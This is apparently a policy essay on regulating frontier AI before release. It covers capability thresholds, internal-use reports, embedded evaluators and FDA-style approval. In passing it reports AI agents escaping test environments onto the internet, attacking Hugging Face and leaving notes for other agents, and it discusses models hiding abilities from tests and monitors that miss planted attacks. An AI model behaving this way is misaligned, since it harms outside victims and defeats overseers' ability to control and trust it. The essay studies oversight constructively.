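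Research spending is a better trigger than revenue for duties aimed at harm before release, because a laboratory has to spend money before it has anything to sell. Lawmakers could also combine it with computing power. The states apply most of their early duties only to companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying under either one. If a law covers companies that exceed *either* threshold, a developer has to stay under both to avoid it, but the law also covers more harmless firms. That seems acceptable for a light duty such as registration, but a costly duty needs a closer link to danger.

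### What companies do when a model reaches a threshold

Many developers already use such a link in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of these policies and found capability thresholds in nine. A company first identifies a way a model could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes how capable a model would have to be for this to become a serious danger, tests its models for that ability, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it.

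OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model reaches the High level for biology if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with only basic technical training) create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model reaches the Critical level if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

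The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared worked similarly, requiring a set of safeguards for each threshold, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The Critical level avoids the main weakness of a rule that takes effect at release, but OpenAI can apply it only once there is a model to test. By then, someone could steal the weights. The test itself may also be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on how well they could hack, so a duty to contain models only after they have shown they can hack might have come too late.

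Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if heavy duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. A test may also miss the ability. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Connecting a model to new tools can also bring out abilities it did not show on its own.

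One remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the developer must start building them by the time the model reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. This assumes that the ability grows smoothly and that somebody knows where the dangerous level is. The European Code of Practice applies the idea less precisely. Signatories must define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, which lets them plan for it.

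### How well developers can forecast abilities

If developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, they could have safeguards ready from the start. METR recommends that they try to predict them and avoid building models their safeguards could not handle.

Developers can predict some of a model's abilities very well, but not all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also did well at predicting the model's success on a set of programming problems. But the report describes another task on which larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending that trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

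Predicting text is also very different from helping to make a weapon. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to relate simple skills to more complex ones by comparing about a hundred public models. They found that some abilities which seemed to appear suddenly in fact followed a smooth curve, and that results on simple tests could predict how well a model like GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

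Lourie, Hu and Cho reported less encouraging evidence in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

A forecast also fails if developers change their methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that many people in 2024 expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be massive and trained with much more computing power than GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from training in reasoning and from using more computing power to answer each question.

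Predictions based on broad trends have also been too slow. A developer that relied on METR's older estimate, that the length of task models can complete doubles every seven months, would have expected about 3.3-fold growth over one year. The newer estimates of a four-month doubling time imply 8-fold growth.

Forecasts are useful for deciding how much protection to prepare, but a law should not excuse a developer from testing a model because the developer predicted it would be harmless. Officials can require developers to record each forecast before training and compare it with the result. If a developer repeatedly underestimates the danger, officials could soon use that record to challenge its next forecast.

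### Starting at internal use

The start of internal use is a more definite event. Before it, the developer has to decide which staff may use the model and which files and tools it can reach, so this is a natural time for a check. METR argues that developers should at least test for dangerous abilities before *widespread* internal use.

The law would have to define "use" more carefully than the states define "extensively". For example, the duty could begin when anyone outside the testing team gives the model a task and the company intends to keep the result, or when the model gets permission to change the company's real files. A developer could still call the work a trial, but its access logs would be evidence that the duty had begun.

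This trigger would have covered Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement. It would have missed the attack on Hugging Face and the run of 20 September, because the agents involved were being trained or tested. It works for the dangers of internal use, but duties that begin earlier have to cover the dangers of training and testing.

### What happened when governments tried to define dangerous research

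Biologists have had the same trouble with a trigger based on forecasts. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments could make a virus deadlier or help it spread. To prevent an outbreak, a regulator has to recognise those experiments before anyone does them.

On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. When the pause ended, the *New York Times* reported that it had affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had exempted ten of them during the pause. Some of the exempted work aimed to develop mice in which scientists could study MERS and test treatments.

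In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a framework that had a narrower definition. A project needed special review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them seriously ill. By early 2023, only three projects had gone through this review. As with the few chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency rejected, the small number alone does not show whether the review was working. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework that year for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

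An experiment in Wuhan shows why the phrase mattered. NIH was paying for work on bat coronaviruses there through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. It decided that the work fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus then became sicker than mice infected with the original, which NIH told Congress in 2021 was an unexpected result. (NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it.)

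As a precaution, NIH had made the grant conditional on EcoHealth reporting immediately if an altered virus grew ten times as much as it should. NIH said that EcoHealth failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. The precaution was sound either way, because a limit measured during the work can catch a result that nobody predicted, but it depends on the researchers to report the measurement.

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. It listed the kinds of experimental result that required review. It also explained that the disputed phrase meant relevant experts had to see more than a trivial chance of the result, but did not have to be confident it would happen. Research institutions had a year to prepare.

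On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and required agencies to suspend such work in the United States until the new policy was ready. Its definition covered research that could have significant consequences for society by making a disease-causing agent more harmful or transmissible. NIH asked the institutions it funded to identify such work by the end of June, and that summer it moved to suspend dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the early September deadline for the new policy.

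In eleven years, the government moved from a broad pause to a narrow definition, then to a longer list, then to another broad pause. The broad pauses stopped useful work, and the narrow definition may have missed dangerous work. AI developers face a harder problem in one respect, because a virologist usually plans a particular change to a particular virus, while a training run improves many abilities at once. But AI officials can use computing power as a rough measure of scale before the work starts, and virologists have no such measure.

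### Checks from planning to release

Since each trigger becomes known at a different time, a law can attach a different duty to each stage.

Before training, a developer knows its budget, the planned number of operations and its own forecast. Erben and colleagues propose that it notify officials when it commits the computing resources. A check at this point can show whether the developer can protect the model's weights against theft and whether the training environments are closed to the internet, but not what the model will be able to do. The Centre for Future Generations would go further and have governments define some systems as too risky to develop, but the history of gain-of-function research suggests that any such definition should be narrow and easy to revise.

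During training, the developer can test intermediate versions of the model and compare the results with the forecast. Suppose a run uses 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 100 days, and the developer tests the model at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubles. The tests fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving none in the last 36 days, when the model is most capable. The law should therefore also set a maximum number of days between tests, and it should require an immediate check if a model reaches a system it was not supposed to reach. The second requirement would have applied on 26 May 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, nearly seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

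Before a company uses a model internally, testers can examine the version staff will receive, with the tools it will have. They can find out whether the model has a dangerous ability, whether the company can see what it is doing, and whether someone can cut off its access quickly. If the developer later trains the model further or connects it to something important, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the testers have to repeat the relevant tests.

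Before release, testers can try to get around the safeguards that customers will encounter. They can also compare the product with the version staff have been using and ask what went wrong during that use. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should also test the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

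## Getting information out of the laboratory

Checks before release work only if somebody outside the company knows what is happening inside it. As Kwon and Casper note, a model in internal use attracts none of the complaints, outside research or press reports that a released one does, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack because it was the victim, but if a model quietly spoiled its own developer's safety research, no outside victim would be there to notice.

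A government can require regular reports, require reports of incidents, or protect employees who speak up. It can also send in auditors, have outside evaluators work inside the company, or station its own inspectors there. Greater access tells the government more but puts more of the company's secrets at risk.

### What a report on internal use should contain

The state laws require regular summaries of the risks of internal use but specify little about their contents. Two groups tried to fill this gap in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to producing one report that would satisfy California, New York and the European Union. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers to answer.

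Delaney and colleagues organise their report around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. The developer has to discuss all three for both the model and the company's own staff. For the model, means covers whether it could do serious harm without anyone catching it. Motive covers how it behaved when testers made it appear that nobody was watching, and any worrying behaviour that staff saw in ordinary use. Opportunity covers which systems the model can reach, how much of the code it writes goes into use without a person reading it, and how often the company's monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

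They expect arguments from means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity are strongest if the company regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. They think that in the long run developers will depend most on evidence that a model isn't inclined to do harm, which is hard to get because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues ask more about scale, including what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models, whether the models work without human direction for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A sharp rise in the first two could show officials, well before the company had a new product, that it was automating its research. They also count a publicly available model if staff use it for sensitive work such as building its successor. That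 seems right, because much of the danger comes from what the model can access inside the company.

The table combines the two proposals.

| Subject | What the developer should report | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Results on tests of software engineering and AI research, and any large lead over the company's public models | The public, after a short delay if necessary |
| Use | Main tasks, length of unsupervised work, and share of changes that people review | The public in outline, officials in detail |
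| Behaviour | Unauthorised actions, and results of tests in which the model appeared to be unwatched | The public in outline, officials in detail |
| Controls | Limits on access, monitoring, and results of attempts to defeat both | The public in outline, officials in detail |
| Staff | Vetting, security violations, and numbers with access to the weights or to versions without safety filters | Officials only |

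Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer report every three months, and within 14 days if a riskier model or a serious unforeseen incident undermines the previous report's argument that internal use is safe. On that timetable, a report on Claude Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. After one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May, a new report would have been due by 9 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The June date assumes that OpenAI understood in May what it was seeing, but the leaders of its later security response did not understand it at the time.

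The main weakness of these reports is that the developer writes them. Delaney and colleagues would require the developer to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain anything it left out. Even a candid report can be hard to check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report and noted that it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but an official who had only the report would have had to trust the company's account of it.

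### What can stay confidential

A detailed report could help the people it is meant to guard against. A dishonest employee could learn from it which actions the company monitors, and a thief could learn who has access to the weights. Delaney and colleagues therefore put everything about staff in a separate annex that only regulators see. They add that a misbehaving AI system might also obtain a report, so developers should consider this risk when deciding what to redact.

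Disclosure can also expose commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before release and push rivals to speed up their own research. They suggest that developers publish only summaries or adjusted figures, delay some details, and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

This objection is a good reason to keep details from the public, but not from officials. A thief gains little from reading that a company's monitors missed three of fifty planted attacks, but a great deal from reading which three. Officials need to know which three, or they can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem. But an agency that collects the weaknesses of every developer in one place becomes an attractive target. Officials could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive pages at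 the company and taking no copies.

Embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a regulator has to be able to find out how little supervision a developer's models get. Charnock and colleagues admit that disclosing this may attract scrutiny, and that no method of disclosure can remove the risk entirely.

### Incident reports and the fear of keeping records

Officials learn what went wrong from incident reports, which current laws require within days of a discovery and which need to reveal little about how a model works. But reporting fails when the developer does not notice the incident, or when the law defines incidents too narrowly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is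 an allegation, but if the number is even roughly right, a law that mostly covers deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses may have missed dozens of warnings. Delaney and colleagues want developers to use a low threshold when they list a model's misbehaviour, so that the lists include small warnings.

The lawsuit also shows why a developer might record fewer incidents if it expects prosecutors to read its log. If a reporting duty strengthens that incentive, officials could end up knowing less than before.

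American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for a developer that promptly reports a near miss, while leaving victims free to sue for any harm.

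A law can also require records that don't depend on anyone's candour. A computer can automatically log every command an agent gives and every outside system it contacts, and officials could treat a missing log as a violation in itself. These logs would not preserve an email in which an engineer frankly says she is worried, so officials would still need to hear that from her.

### Employees who speak up

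An employee can report something that managers have missed or hidden, and can do so the same day. The OpenAI employees who knew about the German wiki, for example, could have told an official weeks before the company confirmed the incident. How much secrecy is lost depends mostly on whom the employee tells. An agency that can keep a secret is safer to tell than a newspaper, provided the agency acts on the information.

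Fear is the usual obstacle to getting information out of a laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones.

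Whichever account is right, the dispute shows that employees can find it hard to know which conversations are safe. California's special protections cover only staff who work on critical safety risks. A broader law could specify which officials and evaluators any employee may talk to and what they may discuss.

### Audits and the White House Accord

An auditor compares the developer's claims with the evidence inside the company, and can also find faults that the developer has overlooked. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

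An audit is slower than an incident report and covers only the period the auditor looked at. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, so that it could assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions. The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before one of OpenAI's agents left the first known note for other agents on an internal system.

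Auditors who see only the finished product have even less chance of catching a problem in training. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

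*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers each need privacy from the other. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its model to answer them, and a good result then means very little. The paper considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to run a test without either side seeing the other's material.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much access they will have, or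 whom they will report to. A company could therefore keep its promise while hiring a weak auditor or showing a strong one very little.

Even a strong auditor with good access may be wrong about what a model will do next. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results mean much outside the tested settings.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, explained that the evaluators would observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. They could then report problems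 as they happened.

The companies were less generous in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would presumably discourage people from giving the evaluators unfavourable information. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

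On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first agreement to give an outside evaluator, METR, employee-like access, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the main terms, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

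OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The table compares two of them with METR's agreement at Anthropic. The terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
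|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; monitoring records; some researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records of past runs |
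| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce matters most for harm before release. Its staff can examine a model the public can't see, but they can't publish what they find. Their full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read it, but officials and potential victims may not. Transluce can at least publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

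Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, similarly complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something to reveal. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

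The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these terms. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have understood the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May, but a team reviewing selected alignment tests probably would not have. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closer to the first kind of access, because it covers records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. METR would choose what to investigate within that run, but it could still miss trouble in a smaller one.

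### Whether assessors can be independent

Evaluators who rely on a developer for money may hesitate to embarrass it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so it also benefits commercially when customers trust it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The main audience for Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an inspector.

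Some evaluators avoid payment from the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

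These precautions reduce an evaluator's financial dependence on the developer, but not its dependence on access. The developer still chooses its assessors and decides whether to invite them back, and an evaluator that loses access to the leading developers has little left to evaluate. Even a nonprofit that accepts no fee can face this pressure.

Judging by nuclear regulation, who controls the money seems to matter more than where it comes from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long recovered most of its budget from fees on the industry it regulates, but a power company can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. Developers could pay a compulsory charge into a fund, and an official body could choose the evaluators. That body would also need to be independent, but developers could not dismiss their evaluators.

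### Resident inspectors

The Commission also stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each site. Its long-standing rules require a plant to give them office space and the same access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room during the night shift and see what is happening.

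This access is close to what METR has at Anthropic, but it rests on law rather than an agreement, so the plant cannot refuse it, narrow it or let it expire. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its scheme with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for the government.

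Inspectors can be present for years and still miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had developed over several years while the Commission had inspectors at the plant. Inspectors need to know where to look, and someone has to act on what they see.

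An inspector at an AI developer would in some ways have a harder job than one at a nuclear reactor. A reactor has a licence and operating limits, so the inspector can check whether the operators comply with them. An AI developer changes its models constantly and writes most of its own safety rules. Resident inspectors would also learn commercially valuable secrets, and anyone with broad access is a target for spies. A government could reduce these risks by vetting inspectors, keeping their work on the company's machines, and restricting where they may work afterwards. It would also have to recruit people who understand frontier models and could earn far more by building them.

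### Whether government institutes could check what developers tell them

The United States and Britain already employ people with this expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national-security risks before release. However, AI Frontiers described these tests in 2025 as voluntary and called for extending them to earlier stages of development. The UK AI Security Institute, also part of a government department, likewise relies on agreements with developers rather than powers of its own.

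The two institutes can do useful work when companies cooperate. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The institutes found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. The institutes can check what a developer shows them, but they cannot demand to see a model it has not disclosed.

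The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses. But the Office has to know enough to make a request, and a developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model it uses only internally. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

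The institutes started small by the industry's standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In 2024 the European Commission planned to give the AI Office more than 140 staff, who would cover all of its work, not just frontier models. These starting figures are a poor guide to what each body can do now. But Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, twenty times the American institute's allowance for 2024.

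Delaney and colleagues warn that the value of reports is limited by the regulator's ability to assess them. An agency with a small staff could start by checking a few claims thoroughly. It could pick one claim from a quarterly report, such as the share of a model's code that people review, and ask to see the logs for a week it chooses. It would need a few good engineers and the legal right to see the logs. CAISI and the British institute have engineers but depend on the developer's consent, while the AI Office can demand the logs if the Act covers the model.

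## Setting what a developer must show

An official who can read a developer's logs and question its staff may still be unsure whether a model is dangerous. The law therefore has to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer can carry on if the state must show that the model is dangerous, but has to wait if the developer must show that it is safe.

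The burden of proof depends on how much evidence is needed to meet it. A developer's duty to show safety is light if a page of test results satisfies it, and so is the state's duty to show danger if one worrying result is enough.

### Three standards

The weakest standard, disclose and proceed, requires a developer only to publish what it is doing about the risks. California's SB 53 mostly works this way. A large developer writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it, so the protection depends on what the company chooses to promise. When METR compared twelve company policies, eight set conditions for halting a model's development and nine for halting its deployment. A company that promises neither could comply with SB 53 without ever having to halt.

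Under the second standard, the developer sends its evidence to officials and may proceed after a fixed period unless they object. Under the third, it may proceed only once they approve.

| Standard | If officials do nothing | If the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose and proceed | The developer continues | The developer continues | SB 53 |
| Proceed unless the regulator objects | The developer starts when the period ends | Officials can stop it, if the law accepts lack of evidence as a reason | Human trials of a new drug |
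| Proceed only with approval | The developer waits | The developer waits | Sale of a new drug |

### Permission to test a drug and permission to sell it

American drug law uses the second standard for human trials. Since the 1962 amendments, officials have been able to demand animal tests before a company gives a new drug to anyone. The company sends the FDA an application containing the test results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or lets the trial start sooner. While the application is in effect, the company may ship the drug without the approval a new drug otherwise needs, according to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*.

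The FDA can put a trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable risk or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The company therefore has to supply the evidence, even though it may start the trial if the FDA doesn't respond.

In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA discussed a request that holds take effect only after a company had exhausted its appeals, unless the safety or rights of the people in the trial were at stake. FDA answered that its reviewers had little time to decide (thirty days), and that a company could significantly change a trial after it began.

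The trials get larger as the evidence improves. The first ones test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and later ones test whether the drug helps patients and what harm it does. To sell the drug, the company must then apply for approval and meet the third standard.

Training a frontier model is more like a drug trial than a drug sale, because the activity that produces the evidence can itself do harm. Officials therefore have to decide before they know much. How long they take also matters. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a 30-day wait lasts a quarter of the doubling time. A 180-day review lasts about one and a half doublings, long enough for rivals who did not have to wait to nearly triple the length of task their models can complete.

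### What drug approval cost

The best-known evidence against requiring approval is the economist Sam Peltzman's study of the 1962 requirement that companies prove a drug works. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he concluded that patients lost far more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

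According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman found that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective drugs less common. By his own figures, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that by 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. These figures look even worse than Peltzman's, but they cover the whole change over the period, including inflation, whereas he was trying to isolate the effect of the law. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation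 was a major cause of the higher costs and that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational firms. Wildavsky worried that heavy precaution would have the same effect.

Approval also gives officials a reason to be too cautious. A patient injured by an approved drug can complain to a newspaper or a court, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug often never knows it existed.

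One reply to Peltzman is that drug research was getting harder anyway. Economists tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which the 1962 law did not cover. Research productivity also fell in Britain, but not as much, so the law probably explains part of the American decline.

A second reply is that the calculations depend on things nobody can measure well. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" such studies got from the policy community. It concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily. Neither the risks nor the benefits are known precisely, and people value them differently.

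Peltzman also compared the 1962 law with the 1938 law, not with an absence of regulation. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law. Even if his figures are right, they show the added cost of making companies prove that a drug works, not just that it is safe. Proposals for frontier AI mostly concern safety, and none would make a developer prove that its chatbot is useful.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines two recent cases where the government made approval easier. After a 2017 reform, more companies entered the market for generic drugs and prices fell. The reform discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. Faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought net benefits that the paper calls unprecedented. This supports Peltzman's view that delay can do great harm. But the vaccines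 were still tested on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the case is better evidence for deciding quickly than for testing less.

### Whether drug approval would suit frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask how much of this system would work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. The power to block a product lets the regulator insist on proper tests, and the results give it a basis for its decision. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, and most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than from waiting for a decision.

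Several features of drug regulation do transfer to AI. The leading AI developers are few and well known, and a data centre could reveal a large training run that the developer had not reported. Like a drug company, a developer that expects to need permission for its next model also has a reason to behave well with its current one.

The differences are larger:

- **The product.** Results from thousands of patients add up because they all take the same molecule. Results from a frontier model may not, because developers keep changing it.
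- **The risks.** Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong. They know to look for liver damage, for example, and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI, and testers tend to examine the dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
- **The witnesses.** Hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians all know when a drug trial is happening. An AI developer can test a model without anyone outside noticing.
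- **The unsold product.** A failed drug can sit on a shelf fairly safely. Because of the risk of theft, the paper asks whether approval for AI should come before a large training run rather than before release.

Drug regulators have partly avoided the wait for slow evidence by accepting substitutes. They may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI testers do something similar when they use a simulated network in place of a real one. Doctors can check later whether smaller tumours meant longer lives, but there is no record of AI catastrophes against which to check the simulations.

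Enforcement requires staff as well as legal powers. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish studies once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but that governments could create them by starting with lighter rules and learning, as the United States did between 1906 and 1962. They admit this may not work if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

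The events of 2026 strengthen their point about harm during development and weaken the objection that nobody can observe the tests. Some outside evaluators now work inside developers, though only by agreement. For training runs, the 30-day standard looks like a better starting point than full approval. Officials could order a hold if the developer gave too little evidence of containment, without having to certify that a model that doesn't exist yet will be safe. Like the FDA, they would need notice of any major change to the plan.

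### A safety case for a training run

A developer can present the evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it.

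Suppose a developer plans to spend 100 days training a model on hacking exercises. Its safety case would have five parts.

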